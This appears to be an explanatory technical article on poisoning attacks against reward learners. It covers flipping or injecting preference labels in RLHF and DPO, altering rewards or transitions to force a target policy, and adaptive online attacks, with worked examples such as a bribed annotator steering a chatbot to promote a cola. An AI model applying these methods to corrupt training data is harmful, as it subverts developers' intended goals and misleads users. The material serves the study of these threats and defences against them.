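# Poisoned rewards, demonstrations and preferences as attacks on reward learners

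## What reward learners learn from and what an attacker can change

A reward learner is a machine-learning system that learns its goal from feedback in the form of numerical rewards, demonstrations or comparisons between options. An attacker alters part of that feedback during training so that the finished system pursues something other than what its developers intended. Suppose a company trains a chatbot on the judgements of paid annotators, who read two answers to the same question and mark the better one. A drinks maker bribes one of these annotators. Whenever one of the two answers praises the maker's cola, she marks that answer as better, even if she thinks it is worse, and she labels everything else honestly. If enough of the training labels are hers, the chatbot learns to recommend the cola more often than it would have if all the labels were honest.

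Researchers have described each part of this invented case. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, point out that attackers can sign up as annotators on crowdsourcing sites, get hired through an outsourcing firm, or bribe existing annotators. Malware on a user's device could also submit comparisons in that user's name. Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-Venom*, name marketing as a motive, with Coca-Cola among their example targets. They also consider that an outsider might add comparisons to public datasets, which developers often train on because collecting comparisons is expensive.

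### States, rewards and policies

The basic terms come from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to act to collect reward over time. The standard model is the Markov decision process. Suppose a robot cleans a corridor and a hall. The robot's location is the *state*. At each time step it takes an *action*, either cleaning where it is or moving to the other place. The *reward* is a number assigned to each state-action pair. Cleaning the corridor earns 1, cleaning the dirtier hall earns 2, and moving earns 0. A transition function gives the probability of each next state; here, moving always succeeds. A *policy*, π, is a rule for choosing actions. A deterministic policy picks one action in each state, while a stochastic policy assigns each action a probability π(a|s).

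The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ. The *value* of a state under a policy, V(s), is the expected sum of discounted rewards from that state onward. If γ is 0.9 and the policy is to go to the hall and keep cleaning there, the value of the hall is 2 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.81 × 2 + … = 20. The value of the corridor is 0.9 × 20 = 18, because the robot spends one step moving, which delays every reward by a step.

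The *Q-value*, Q(s, a), is the expected discounted sum if the robot takes action a now and follows the policy afterwards:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × (expected value of the next state)

In the corridor, moving has a Q-value of 18, while cleaning once before moving has a Q-value of 1 + 0.9 × 18 = 17.2. Moving is better by 0.8, so going to the hall is the optimal policy, meaning that no other policy has a higher value. The optimal policy depends on the discount factor as well as the rewards. If γ were below 0.5, the robot would do better to stay in the corridor forever.

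That gap of 0.8 also determines how much an attacker must change the reward. If the attacker raises the reward for cleaning the corridor from 1 to anything above 1.8, a reward-maximising robot that starts in the corridor will never leave. Finding the smallest such change in general is an optimisation problem known as policy teaching. Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020) study it for both discounted reward and average reward per step in *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks*. To cover both with one set of equations, they subtract a policy's average score from each reward inside the Q-value, so their Q-values are lower by a constant than the standard ones used here.

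### Rewards, demonstrations and comparisons

An ordinary reinforcement learner receives numerical rewards directly. It may have the whole table of rewards and transitions in advance and use it to compute the best policy, which is called planning. Or it may start without the table and learn by trial and error from the reward that follows each action.

In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the learner receives demonstrations instead of numerical rewards, such as recordings of a person steering the robot, and looks for a reward function that would explain the demonstrated behaviour. Usually more than one fits. If a person steers the robot straight from the corridor to the hall, and cleaning the corridor earns 1, then any reward above about 1.11 for cleaning the hall, whether 2 or 200, explains the choice (again with γ at 0.9). To settle on one reward function, an IRL method therefore needs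 a further assumption about how demonstrators behave, and someone who controls the demonstrations can exploit that assumption.

Learning from pairwise preferences requires less from people, who only have to say which of two options they prefer. For a language model, the prompt x is the state and the whole answer y is the action. Nothing follows the answer, so the discount factor is 0. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) treats this setting, a contextual bandit, as a special case of the Markov decision process. People can also compare longer sequences of actions, such as two recordings of the cleaning robot, in which case the discounted sum of rewards replaces the reward of a single answer.

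To get from choices to numbers, most methods assume the Bradley–Terry model. It supposes that each answer has a hidden reward r(x, y) and that people choose answer y over answer z with probability

P(y ≻ z | x) = exp r(x, y) / [exp r(x, y) + exp r(x, z)] = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, z)),

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). Equal rewards give a coin toss. A gap of 1 gives the better answer about 73% of the votes, and a gap of 3 gives it about 95%. Only the gap matters: adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes no probability. An attacker, likewise, only has to shift differences.

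Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses this model in two stages. In the first, the developer fits a reward model to the comparisons, choosing r to minimise the sum of −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) over the dataset, where y⁺ is the answer that the annotator preferred and y⁻ the other one. In the second, the developer trains the policy to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ μ).

Here μ is the reference policy, usually the language model as it stood before preference training. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and β sets the price of moving away from μ. (Some authors count three stages, because they include the earlier round of supervised training that produces μ.)

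In theory, the second stage has an exact solution: the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to μ(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β). Suppose μ gives two answers equal probability and the reward model scores one of them 1 point higher. With β = 1, the trained policy gives the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time. With β = 0.1, the odds in its favour are about 22,000 to 1. A low β can therefore turn a modest error in the reward model, whether accidental or planted, into near-certain behaviour.

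Direct preference optimisation (DPO) removes the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, turned the exact solution around, so that the reward appears as β log(π(y|x)/μ(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from the other's, and what remains is a loss that involves the policy alone:

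L(π) = −average of log σ( β log [π(y⁺|x)/μ(y⁺|x)] − β log [π(y⁻|x)/μ(y⁻|x)] ).

Minimising the DPO loss raises the probability of preferred answers and lowers that of rejected ones. Rafailov and colleagues show that the gradient gives the most weight to pairs where the current policy's ranking disagrees most with the label. So once the policy has begun to rank a pair as honest annotators would, a reversed label on that pair carries more weight than a correct one.

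### Four questions that fix a threat model

Results about attacks and defences hold only relative to a threat model, which specifies what the attacker can alter, knows and wants, and how the attacker's effort is measured. Two papers on "preference poisoning" can differ on all four.

In reward poisoning, the attacker changes the rewards the learner trains on. An offline attacker edits the reward table or the stored data before training begins, while an online attacker replaces rewards during training as the learner earns them. Rakhsha and colleagues also let the attacker change the transitions between states. Attacks on preference data are usually divided into those that flip existing labels and those that inject new comparisons. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025) considers an annotator who can set any label but cannot change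 the prompt or the two answers, and argues that this is the most realistic case. Injecting comparisons gives the attacker more freedom, because they also write the answers, but it doesn't give them control over training. In the attack studied by Baumgärtner and colleagues, the attacker has no say in how the developer uses the dataset.

**What does the attacker know?** A white-box attacker knows the whole system, including its training data and model architecture, while a black-box attacker knows little or nothing about how it works. The attacker in Nika and colleagues knows the clean dataset, the reference policy, the learning algorithm and the environment. Rakhsha and colleagues assume full knowledge of the original rewards and transitions, but not of the learner's algorithm. Wu and colleagues vary the assumption, and in their most restricted setting the attacker knows only part of the dataset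 and does not know the model's architecture. The bribed annotator is in roughly that position. Full knowledge is a strong assumption, usually made to study the worst case. If a proof shows that a fully informed attacker must flip at least 500 labels, a less informed attacker with the same powers must also flip at least 500. But an attack that succeeds with full knowledge may be beyond an outsider.

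Some attackers only want the system to perform badly, and most earlier work on label flipping in classification assumed this goal. Most work on reward learners instead assumes that the attacker has a target policy, written π†. If the learner maximises reward, the attacker has to make π† better than every other policy by a margin ε, because the learner might choose either policy in a tie. Preference-trained models have stochastic policies, so the attacker instead has to bring the trained policy within a distance ε of π†. Nika and colleagues use this condition, as does *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026). Although both conditions use ε, increasing it makes the attacker's task harder in the first and easier in the second.

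Some targeted attacks aim at particular items rather than a whole policy. Wu and colleagues study promotion and demotion, in which the attacker wants chosen items to score above or below as many alternatives as possible under the learned reward. A firm might demote a competitor's product, or someone might try to stop a chatbot from giving vaccine information when people ask about an infectious disease.

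**How is the attack cost measured?** For rewards, the cost is a norm of the changes, a single number for their overall size. If the attacker adds 0.5 to one of the robot's rewards and subtracts 0.5 from another, the ℓ₁ norm is 1, the sum of the absolute changes, and the ℓ∞ norm is 0.5, the largest absolute change. Offline studies commonly use ℓ∞. Rakhsha and colleagues argue that the cost accumulated over time is more relevant online, because every step where the reward needs altering adds to it.

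The size of an attack on preferences is measured in labels. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* minimizes the number of flips needed to bring the policy close enough to π†, with or without a cap of K flips, while Nika and colleagues count the comparisons added. A flip has more effect than an addition because it also removes an honest vote. If 100 annotators judge one pair and split 60 to 40, an attacker can force a tie by flipping 10 votes or by adding 20.

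Proofs sometimes need a continuous measure of the attacker's changes instead of a count of flipped labels. Kusaka and colleagues let the attacker adjust the probability that a pair receives a given label, and assume a learner that minimises its expected loss under those probabilities. Real datasets have only a few labels per pair, often one, so the number of flips needed in practice can differ from the number that such a proof gives. Kusaka and colleagues acknowledge this gap and examine it by experiment.

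### Evasion, backdoors and honest mistakes

Poisoning happens during training. An attacker can instead alter the inputs of a finished system, for example by adding noise to a robot's camera image so that its policy picks the wrong action. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) call this evasion in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Evasion requires access to the system's inputs each time the attacker wants an effect, whereas a poisoned policy misbehaves on ordinary inputs without further access. Backdoor attacks combine the two methods, with the attacker planting a pattern in the training data and later presenting it to the finished system to trigger the behaviour.

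Adversarial corruption also differs from ordinary error, although both look like wrong labels. The Bradley–Terry model already allows for disagreement. With a reward gap of 1, about 27% of honest votes go to the worse answer, and fitting the model to many comparisons averages this out. Careless mistakes also do limited harm. If annotators reverse labels at random with a fixed probability below one half, every preference moves towards an even split, but with enough labels the majority still favours the same answer.

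An attacker can concentrate errors on the comparisons they want to change. Suppose a dataset has 100,000 comparisons, of which 2,000 are between a cola and a rival drink, and honest annotators prefer the rival in 1,460 of those. Reversing 1% of all labels at random would leave the rival preferred in about 1,450. An attacker who can reverse 1% of all labels has 1,000 flips and can use them all to favour the cola, which would then be preferred in 1,540 comparisons to the rival's 460. The corruption fraction, the share of the data altered, is the same in both cases, so a method that tolerates 1% random error won't necessarily tolerate 1% error chosen by an attacker.

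Screening the labels by hand does not reliably catch planted ones either. Wu and colleagues note that a preference has no correct answer to check it against, and that a planted label may look exactly like one from a person with unusual tastes.

### Why attackers keep the change small

Attackers still have reasons to limit their changes, which is why the field measures attacks by the smallest change that works. One reason is the risk of detection. Wu and colleagues measure stealth by how far the poisoned model's overall test accuracy falls, reasoning that a visible drop would prompt someone to investigate. Baumgärtner and colleagues assume that a small set of injected comparisons is harder to find than a large one, and that adding a large set would be unrealistic anyway.

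Money and access also limit the attacker. Bribes and fake accounts cost money, and malware reaches only some users' devices. An annotator who labels 2% of a dataset can flip at most 2% of the labels, however much the drinks maker pays her. Theorists combine these limits into an attack budget, the largest cost the attacker may incur.

The budget is only a rough measure of stealth, though. A thousand flips use the same budget whether they come from one annotator or a thousand, but a company that compares its annotators with one another would be far more likely to notice them if they all came from one.

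## The smallest reward change that makes a chosen policy optimal

Researchers first studied this problem for benevolent purposes. In *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation*, Zhang and Parkes (2008) considered a teacher who offers gold stars to encourage good study habits, parents who allow more television if their child comes home after school, and a firm that offers discounts to a shopper. In their formulation, which they called policy teaching, the teacher cannot choose the student's actions but can add rewards to the student's environment. The expected discounted total of these rewards must stay within a budget, and none may be negative, which rules out punishments.

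The problem is much easier when the teacher has already chosen a target policy. A teacher who knows only which results they value has to search for the best policy they can induce within the budget. Zhang and Parkes prove that this search is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time. For a target policy fixed in advance, *Enabling Environment Design via Active Indirect Elicitation* (Zhang and Parkes, 2008) solves the problem with a linear program, which minimises a linear function subject to linear constraints. The method relies on an earlier result from inverse reinforcement learning that the reward functions that make a given policy optimal are exactly those that satisfy a set of linear inequalities. It also requires the target policy to beat the alternatives by a margin ε.

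Their incentives depend only on the state, not on what the agent does there, so they cannot induce some policies. Suppose there are two states, the agent can either stay or move to the other state, and the target policy is "always stay". The agent will stay in the first state only if its reward is at least as high as the second's, and it will stay in the second only if the reverse holds. The two rewards must therefore be equal, which leaves the agent indifferent between staying and moving. Zhang and Parkes note that this problem disappears if rewards can also depend on the action, because the teacher can then reward staying directly. The attacks below all change rewards of this kind.

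A teacher may not know a student's reward function. In Zhang and Parkes's method, the teacher guesses one that fits the student's behaviour so far, offers incentives that would work if the guess were right, and observes the response. If the student doesn't adopt the target policy, the teacher can rule out that guess and possibly many others. *Policy teaching through reward function learning* (Zhang, Parkes and Chen, 2009) gives conditions under which this process converges in a logarithmic number of rounds, so even a large set of candidates takes few rounds to search.

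### Poisoning a stored dataset

In *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control*, Ma, Sun and colleagues (2019) used policy teaching as an attack. The victim learns from a stored dataset whose records each contain a state, an action, a reward and the next state. It estimates transition probabilities by counting and rewards by averaging, then computes the optimal policy for the estimated environment. The attacker knows this procedure and the whole dataset. It changes only the recorded rewards, which it may raise or lower freely, and tries to keep the overall change small.

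To succeed, the attacker must give the target action in every state a Q-value at least ε above that of any other action. These Q-values depend on the optimal policy, which in turn depends on the rewards the attacker is choosing. Ma and colleagues avoid this circularity by computing the Q-values as if the learner will follow the target policy from the next step onward. This works because the margin requirement makes the target policy optimal in any solution. The constraints are then linear and the objective is convex, so every local minimum is a global minimum and standard software can find the smallest reward change.

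Ma and colleagues also prove that a solution exists for every target policy. They give every target action a Q-value of ε and every other action a Q-value of 0, then work backwards to the rewards that produce those values, which are (1 − γ)ε for target actions and −γε for all others. An attacker who writes these rewards into the dataset will make the learner adopt the target policy, although usually by changing the rewards more than necessary.

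Two reward changes of the same size can have different effects. In a two-state test by Ma and colleagues with γ = 0.9, staying earned 1, moving earned 0, and the attacker wanted the agent always to move, with a margin of 1. The smallest successful attack swapped the rewards, which changed each of the four records by 1, so the change had a Euclidean norm of 2. Ma and colleagues also applied reward shaping, a technique that changes rewards to speed up learning without changing the optimal policy. It lowered all four rewards by 1, a change of the same size, but staying remained optimal because it still earned 1 more than moving.

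The attack also worked on larger problems. In a grid of cells with a penalty for each step, the attacker diverted the agent onto a different path to its goal by changing the rewards by 2.64 in Euclidean norm, compared with a norm of 21.61 for the original rewards. In a second grid, a change of 0.38 sent the agent to a more valuable but more distant goal, where the original rewards had a norm of 11.09. The largest changes tended to be near the starting point, where rewards contribute more to the Q-values that decide the route.

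The last experiment used a simulated vehicle whose controller learned from 400 records. The attacker redirected the vehicle from the origin to a point one unit away by changing the rewards by 0.73 in Euclidean norm, compared with a norm of 112.94 for the original rewards. The typical change was about 0.04 per record, and the typical reward had a size of about 5.6. The attacker's choice of target policy is limited, however, because the controller's action is always a linear function of the vehicle's position and velocity, and the policy must be optimal for some quadratic loss. Ma and colleagues solved a stricter, convex version of this problem, so a smaller change may also work.

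### Reducing the number of rival policies

*Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020) covers attacks that change either the rewards or the transitions, for agents that maximise average reward per step. Their extended paper adds discounted rewards and attacks that change rewards and transitions together.

They give each policy π a score, ρ(π). For an agent that maximises average reward, this is the average reward per step. With discounting, it is the expected discounted sum multiplied by 1 − γ, which puts it on the same per-step scale. For the cleaning robot that starts in the corridor, going to the hall has a value of 18 and a score of 1.8. The attack succeeds if

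ρ(π†) ≥ ρ(π) + ε for every deterministic policy π other than π†,

with all scores computed in the poisoned environment. Among the changes that achieve this, the attacker looks for the one with the smallest norm.

The smallest attack depends on the norm used to measure it. Suppose one state has two actions, which earn 1.0 and 0.2, and the attacker wants the second action to earn 0.1 more than the first. The second reward starts 0.8 behind and must finish 0.1 ahead, so the two changes must add up to 0.9. Splitting this equally minimises the Euclidean norm, so the first reward falls by 0.45 to 0.55 and the second rises by 0.45 to 0.65. The size of this change is √(0.45² + 0.45²), or about 0.64, compared with 0.9 for changing only one reward. The equal split is also smallest in the ℓ∞ norm, at 0.45. In the ℓ₁ norm, any split of the 0.9 has the same size, so the attacker can leave one reward untouched.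 Ma and colleagues observe more generally that minimising the ℓ₁ norm can concentrate an attack on a small fraction of the records, which may make it easier to carry out and harder to detect.

An environment with |S| states and |A| actions has |A| to the power |S| deterministic policies. With two actions and 100 states, the target policy has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ rivals, each with its own constraint, which is too many to check one by one. Rakhsha and colleagues prove that the target policy beats every other policy by ε if and only if it beats each of its *neighbours* by ε, where a neighbour differs from it in exactly one state. The attacker therefore only needs to check |S| × (|A| − 1) policies, or 100 in this case.

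Suppose the target policy beats each of its neighbours, the policies that differ from it in one state, by at least ε. Since no single departure improves on the target policy, it is optimal. Now take a rival that departs from it in five states. By a standard result on policy improvement, at least one of those departures can be undone to raise the rival's score. The same argument applies to the four that remain, and so on until only one is left. The resulting policy is a neighbour of the target policy, so it scores at least ε less. The original rival scores lower still, so the target policy beats it by more than ε.

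The lemma requires every policy to visit every state with positive probability. If the agent never reached some state, its choice there would not affect its score, so the target policy could not beat the neighbour that differs only in that state.

When the attacker changes only rewards, the remaining constraints are linear. The transitions are fixed, so the attacker can calculate in advance how often each policy visits each state. A policy's score is therefore a weighted sum of rewards with known weights, and requiring one score to exceed another by ε gives a linear inequality. Every norm used here is convex, so the problem is convex. It always has a solution because the attacker can lower the rewards for non-target actions as far as necessary.

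### Bounds on the attack cost

The cost depends mainly on how far the target policy is behind before the attack. For each state s and non-target action a, Rakhsha and colleagues define a gap, χ(s, a). They subtract the target policy's score from that of the neighbour that takes a in s, add the margin ε, and divide by the share of time that the neighbour spends in s. If the result is negative, the gap is zero. Without the margin, the gap equals the Q-value of taking a once and then following the target policy, minus the value of following the target policy from the start. For average reward, the cost of the cheapest rewards-only attack satisfies

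(α/2) × (largest gap) ≤ attack cost ≤ ‖χ‖ₚ,

where ‖χ‖ₚ is the norm of all the gaps together, in whichever norm p measures the cost. The coefficient α measures how much the next state depends on what the agent does. To find it, take the two state-action pairs whose next-state distributions overlap least, and add up the probability they share. If every pair leads to the same distribution over next states, α is 1. If some two pairs never lead to the same state, α is 0 and the lower bound is uninformative.

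The upper bound comes from an attack that leaves the rewards for target actions unchanged and lowers every other reward by its gap. The lower bound applies to every attack, and it has a factor of one half because the attacker can close a gap from both sides. In the one-state example, the gap is 0.9 and α is 1, so the bounds are 0.45 and 0.9. Splitting the change equally between the two rewards reaches the lower bound in the ℓ∞ norm, while lowering only the first reward reaches the upper bound.

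For discounted rewards, with only rewards altered, the lower bound in Rakhsha and colleagues' extended paper becomes

(1 − γ + γδα)/2 × (largest gap without the margin).

Here δ is the smallest fraction to which the attacker may reduce any transition probability. The 1 − γ appears because a small reward change at every step adds up. With γ = 0.99, an extra 0.01 per step raises a value by 1. Small changes per step can therefore redirect an agent that gives great weight to the future, even when the target policy starts with a much lower value than the optimal one.

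A second example shows how strong this effect can be. There are two states, s₀ and s₁, and the agent is equally likely to start in either. In each state it can stay or move to the other. The discount factor γ is 0.9, and the only nonzero reward is 1 for staying in s₁. The attacker wants the agent always to stay. Under this target policy, s₁ has a value of 10 and s₀ has a value of 0. Leaving s₀ has a Q-value of 0.9 × 10 = 9, which is 9 higher than staying there. In s₁, staying already has a Q-value 10 higher than leaving.

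If the attacker may change rewards only for non-target actions, the reward for leaving s₀ has to fall by 9 just to bring the two choices level. If every reward may change, no single change needs to exceed 0.45:

- Raising the reward for staying in s₀ from 0 to 0.45 gives s₀ a value of 4.5.
- Lowering the reward for staying in s₁ from 1 to 0.55 reduces the value of s₁ to 5.5.
- Lowering the reward for leaving s₀ from 0 to −0.45 gives leaving a Q-value of −0.45 + 0.9 × 5.5 = 4.5, the same as staying.

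If each reward can change by at most c, the value of staying in s₀ can rise to at most 10c, and the value of leaving can fall to no less than 9 − 10c. These values are equal at c = 0.45, so no smaller limit can make the target policy optimal. Staying and moving lead to different states, so α is 0 and the published lower bound is also (1 − 0.9)/2 × 9 = 0.45. Any slightly larger change makes the target policy strictly better.

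The restricted attack needs a change 20 times as large because the agent collects the reward for leaving s₀ only once before it settles in s₁, but it collects the rewards for staying at every step. If the attacker minimises the total change instead, raising the reward for staying in s₀ by 0.9 is enough, which is also far less than the 9 needed by the restricted attack. An online attacker can still benefit from leaving the rewards for target actions alone, because the agent then collects unaltered rewards once it has learned the target policy.

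Ma and colleagues measure the initial gap differently, using the Q-values of the original optimal policy. In the two-state example, an optimal agent that stays in s₀ for one step leaves on the next, so staying merely delays its rewards. Staying has a Q-value of 8.1 and leaving has one of 9, which makes the gap 0.9 instead of 9. Writing Δ for the largest such gap with the margin included, T for the number of records and n for the number of records of the rarest state-action pair, their bounds are

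½(1 − γ) × Δ × n^(1/p) ≤ attack cost ≤ ½(1 + γ) × Δ × T^(1/p).

In the ℓ∞ norm, the last factor on each side is 1, so the bounds don't depend on the size of the dataset. In the ℓ₁ norm, the upper bound grows in proportion to the number of records. For the two-state example without a margin, the ℓ∞ bounds are 0.045 and 0.855. The true smallest reward change, 0.45, lies between them, but this lower bound is a tenth of the one from Rakhsha and colleagues.

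### Changing transitions as well as rewards

An attacker who can change only transitions may be unable to succeed. A policy's score is a weighted average of the rewards it collects, and changing transitions alters only the weights. If all rewards are equal, every policy has the same score whatever the transitions. More generally, if the highest and lowest rewards differ by less than ε, no policy can outscore another by ε.

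Even when a solution exists, it is harder to find. The attacker can no longer compute in advance how often each policy visits each state, because changing the transitions changes those frequencies. The constraints multiply unknown frequencies by unknown transition probabilities, and the problem is generally not convex. It becomes convex again if the attacker changes neither the rewards nor the transitions of target actions.

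Rakhsha and colleagues bound the cost of a combined attack by constructing one in two steps. First, the attacker redirects non-target actions towards the state with the lowest value under the target policy, but only while changing transitions lowers an action's Q-value more per unit of cost than changing rewards. Then the attacker lowers the rewards to close any remaining gap.

Rakhsha and colleagues tested the attacks in two small simulated environments. The first was a chain of four states where the agent could go left or right. Each move succeeded 90% of the time and otherwise sent the agent to a random state. Two states had a reward of 0.5, one had a reward of −0.5, and the experimenters varied the fourth between −5 and 5. The target policy was always to go right. The second environment was a navigation task with nine states and two actions per state.

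In both environments, a larger margin raised the attack cost, but attacks that could change rewards always succeeded. Attacks on the chain that changed only transitions failed once the margin exceeded 0.85 for average reward, in Rakhsha and colleagues' first paper, and 0.75 for discounted reward with γ = 0.99, in the extended version. Changing rewards and transitions together could have a much lower cost than changing either alone, when a unit of reward change counted three times as much as a unit of transition change. The cost of the combined attack was much higher when it left the target actions unchanged.

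Rakhsha and colleagues also lengthened the chain and timed each attack with discounted rewards. The table gives average run times in seconds.

| What the attacker may change | 4 states | 30 states | 100 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards only | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Rewards and transitions, non-target actions only | 0.06 | 0.34 | 1.27 |
| Transitions only | 3.09 | 24.73 | 126.97 |
| Rewards and transitions, any action | 8.35 | 64.98 | 273.20 |

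The convex problems in the first two rows take about a second or less even with 100 states. For the other two, Rakhsha and colleagues approximated a solution by generating altered transition tables that raised the target policy's score, then solving the convex problem starting from each one. The changes they found are enough for these attacks to succeed, but smaller ones might also work. All of these environments are tiny, and Rakhsha and colleagues leave large and continuous ones to future work.

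### Attacks that do not know the learning algorithm

Rakhsha and colleagues' attacker need not know the agent's algorithm, but the attack works only if the agent finds the optimal policy. In *Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack Against Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Gumaste and Singh (2024) argue that this requirement is unrealistic for modern systems that learn from stored data. A dataset contains little evidence about actions that nobody tried, so an algorithm that relies equally on all its estimates may choose an action only because it overestimated that action's value. Many offline algorithms are therefore *pessimistic*, meaning they avoid policies the data do not support. Xu and colleagues also point out that Ma and colleagues' method uses a table of states and actions and cannot scale to problems that require neural networks.

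Their attacker can change rewards in the dataset but doesn't know the learner's algorithm or the environment's dynamics, and cannot watch the training. The attack budget limits both the largest change to any reward and the sum of all changes. The attacker has no target policy and only wants the learner to perform badly, whichever efficient algorithm it uses.

Xu and colleagues assume that the learner finds a policy nearly as good as the best one supported by the data. They need some assumption about the learner because an algorithm that ignored rewards and always returned the same good policy would be immune to attack. If the attacker replaces the rewards in the dataset with those of a false reward function, the data look as if they came from an environment with that function, so the learner will choose a supported policy that scores nearly as well as possible under it. The attacker can then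 guarantee poor performance by making some bad supported policy score clearly higher than every good one.

Checking every supported policy is impractical, so Xu and colleagues approximate this condition with the policy contrast attack. It identifies good and bad policies in the data and changes the rewards so that the good ones look bad and the bad ones look good. Xu and colleagues report that the attack worked in most cases against several leading algorithms on D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets. It also did much more damage than flipping the signs of randomly chosen rewards, which researchers had used to test defences.

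Under the pessimism assumption, the data also limit what the attacker can achieve. Changing rewards does not remove good actions from the dataset or add bad ones, so the attacker can only steer the learner towards behaviour already in it. If every policy supported by the data performs well, no false reward function can make the learner perform badly. A later paper, *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), describes an attack on coverage itself.

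## Poisoning rewards while the agent is learning

An agent that learns online produces its own data and can try any action, so the attacker is not limited to behaviour that already appears in a stored dataset. But the attacker has to alter each reward in real time, before it reaches the agent.

Many online algorithms never settle on one policy, because they keep trying other actions to check their estimates. Rakhsha and colleagues therefore measure an attack's success by the *average mismatch*, the share of the first T steps on which the agent's action differs from the target policy's. For an attack on rewards alone, they measure the attacker's effort by the average size of the reward change per step.

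### Steering a learner with low regret

The argument relies on *regret*, a standard measure of how efficiently an agent learns. If ρ* is the average reward per step of the optimal policy, then

Regret(T) = ρ* × T − (total reward the agent has collected after T steps).

An agent has sublinear regret if its regret per step tends to zero. If its regret after T steps is 100√T, for example, its average regret per step is 1 after 10,000 steps and 0.1 after a million.

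Before training starts, the attacker computes a false reward function under which the target policy π† beats every other policy by a margin ε. During training, the attacker replaces each reward with the one that this function assigns. The agent is then learning in an environment where π† is optimal, and an efficient agent will find it. Rakhsha and colleagues prove that, for average reward,

expected average mismatch ≤ μₘₐₓ / (ε × T) × (expected Regret(T) + 2‖V‖∞).

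Regret here means the agent's regret under the false rewards. ‖V‖∞ is the largest absolute value of any state under the target policy, with the average reward subtracted at each step. μₘₐₓ is the largest share of its time that any neighbour of the target policy spends in the one state where the two policies differ.

The proof gives a lower bound on the reward the agent loses each time it departs from the target policy. Suppose a neighbour takes action a in state s, spends a share μ of its time in s, and scores at least ε less than the target policy. Each time the agent takes a in s, it loses at least ε/μ in expected long-run reward, so an agent with low total regret cannot do this often. The term 2‖V‖∞ accounts for the difference in value between the first and last states, and it does not grow with T.

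For discounted rewards, Rakhsha and colleagues count suboptimal steps instead of measuring regret. A step is suboptimal if no near-optimal policy would take the agent's action. Since the target policy is the only near-optimal policy under the false rewards, the average mismatch is the number of suboptimal steps divided by T. In both cases, the more efficiently an agent learns, the sooner it adopts the attacker's policy.

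The cost can be high even when the mismatch is low, because any change to the rewards for target actions keeps adding to the cost after the agent has learned the target policy. Rakhsha and colleagues therefore leave those rewards unchanged. The attack then adds to the cost only when the agent departs from the target policy, and the expected average cost is at most the largest single change multiplied by the bound on the mismatch. If the agent's regret is sublinear, the mismatch and the cost per step both tend to zero.

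In the two-state example from the previous section, penalising only non-target actions required a change of 9, while spreading the change over all actions required only 0.45 for each (ignoring the margin). Suppose the agent departs from the target 10√T times in T steps. The penalties then change the rewards by at most 90√T in total, whereas spreading the change adds up to about 0.45T because it alters the reward at every step. Spreading the change gives the smaller total up to 40,000 steps. After a million steps, its total is 450,000, compared with at most 90,000 for the penalties.

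Rakhsha and colleagues tested online attacks in their four-state chain and nine-state navigation task, with a margin of 0.1 and 20 runs per setting. One agent used UCRL, an algorithm with sublinear regret that plans for the most favourable environment consistent with its data. The other used Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated Q-values and updates one entry after each step.

The attack that left feedback for target actions unchanged made both agents follow the target policy with only small changes to the feedback overall. When the attacker also changed the feedback for target actions, the total amount of change grew in proportion to time. Against UCRL, both the share of steps on which the agent departed from the target policy and the average change per step kept falling throughout the run. Against Q-learning, both levelled off because the agent explored at random at a constant rate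 and so kept departing from the target. All of these attacks changed transitions as well as rewards, so the experiments do not show how well changing rewards alone would have worked.

### Attacks that respond to the learner's progress

These attacks use the same false reward function throughout training. *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) calls them non-adaptive. An adaptive attacker chooses each change to the reward based on what the agent has learned so far.

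Their victim is a Q-learning agent. Most of the time it takes the action with the highest Q-value in its table, and with a small probability it picks an action at random. After each step it updates one entry:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × (r + δ + γ × highest Q-value in the next state).

Here α is the learning rate, r is the true reward and δ is the attacker's change to that reward, which must lie between −Δ and Δ. The attacker knows the environment and the algorithm and can read the whole table at every step.

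Zhang and colleagues treat the attack as its own Markov decision process. The attacker's state consists of the agent's Q-table and its latest state, action, reward and next state. The attacker chooses δ, and the agent's update rule and the environment determine the attacker's next state. The attacker may care about only a few target states, and tries to minimise the number of steps on which the Q-table favours a non-target action in any of them. The objective counts only these steps, so the attacker can change rewards by any amount within the limit Δ without penalty.

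If Δ is small enough, no attack of this kind can succeed, however cleverly the attacker times the changes. To see why, imagine two other agents that follow exactly the same path as the real one. One always receives Δ more than the true reward, and the other always receives Δ less. The real agent's Q-values must stay between theirs, which converge to the true optimal values plus and minus Δ/(1 − γ). The attacker can therefore bring two Q-values closer together by at most 2Δ/(1 − γ) in the long run. It follows that the agent eventually learns the original optimal policy if

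Δ < (1 − γ)/2 × (smallest gap between the best and second-best action in any state).

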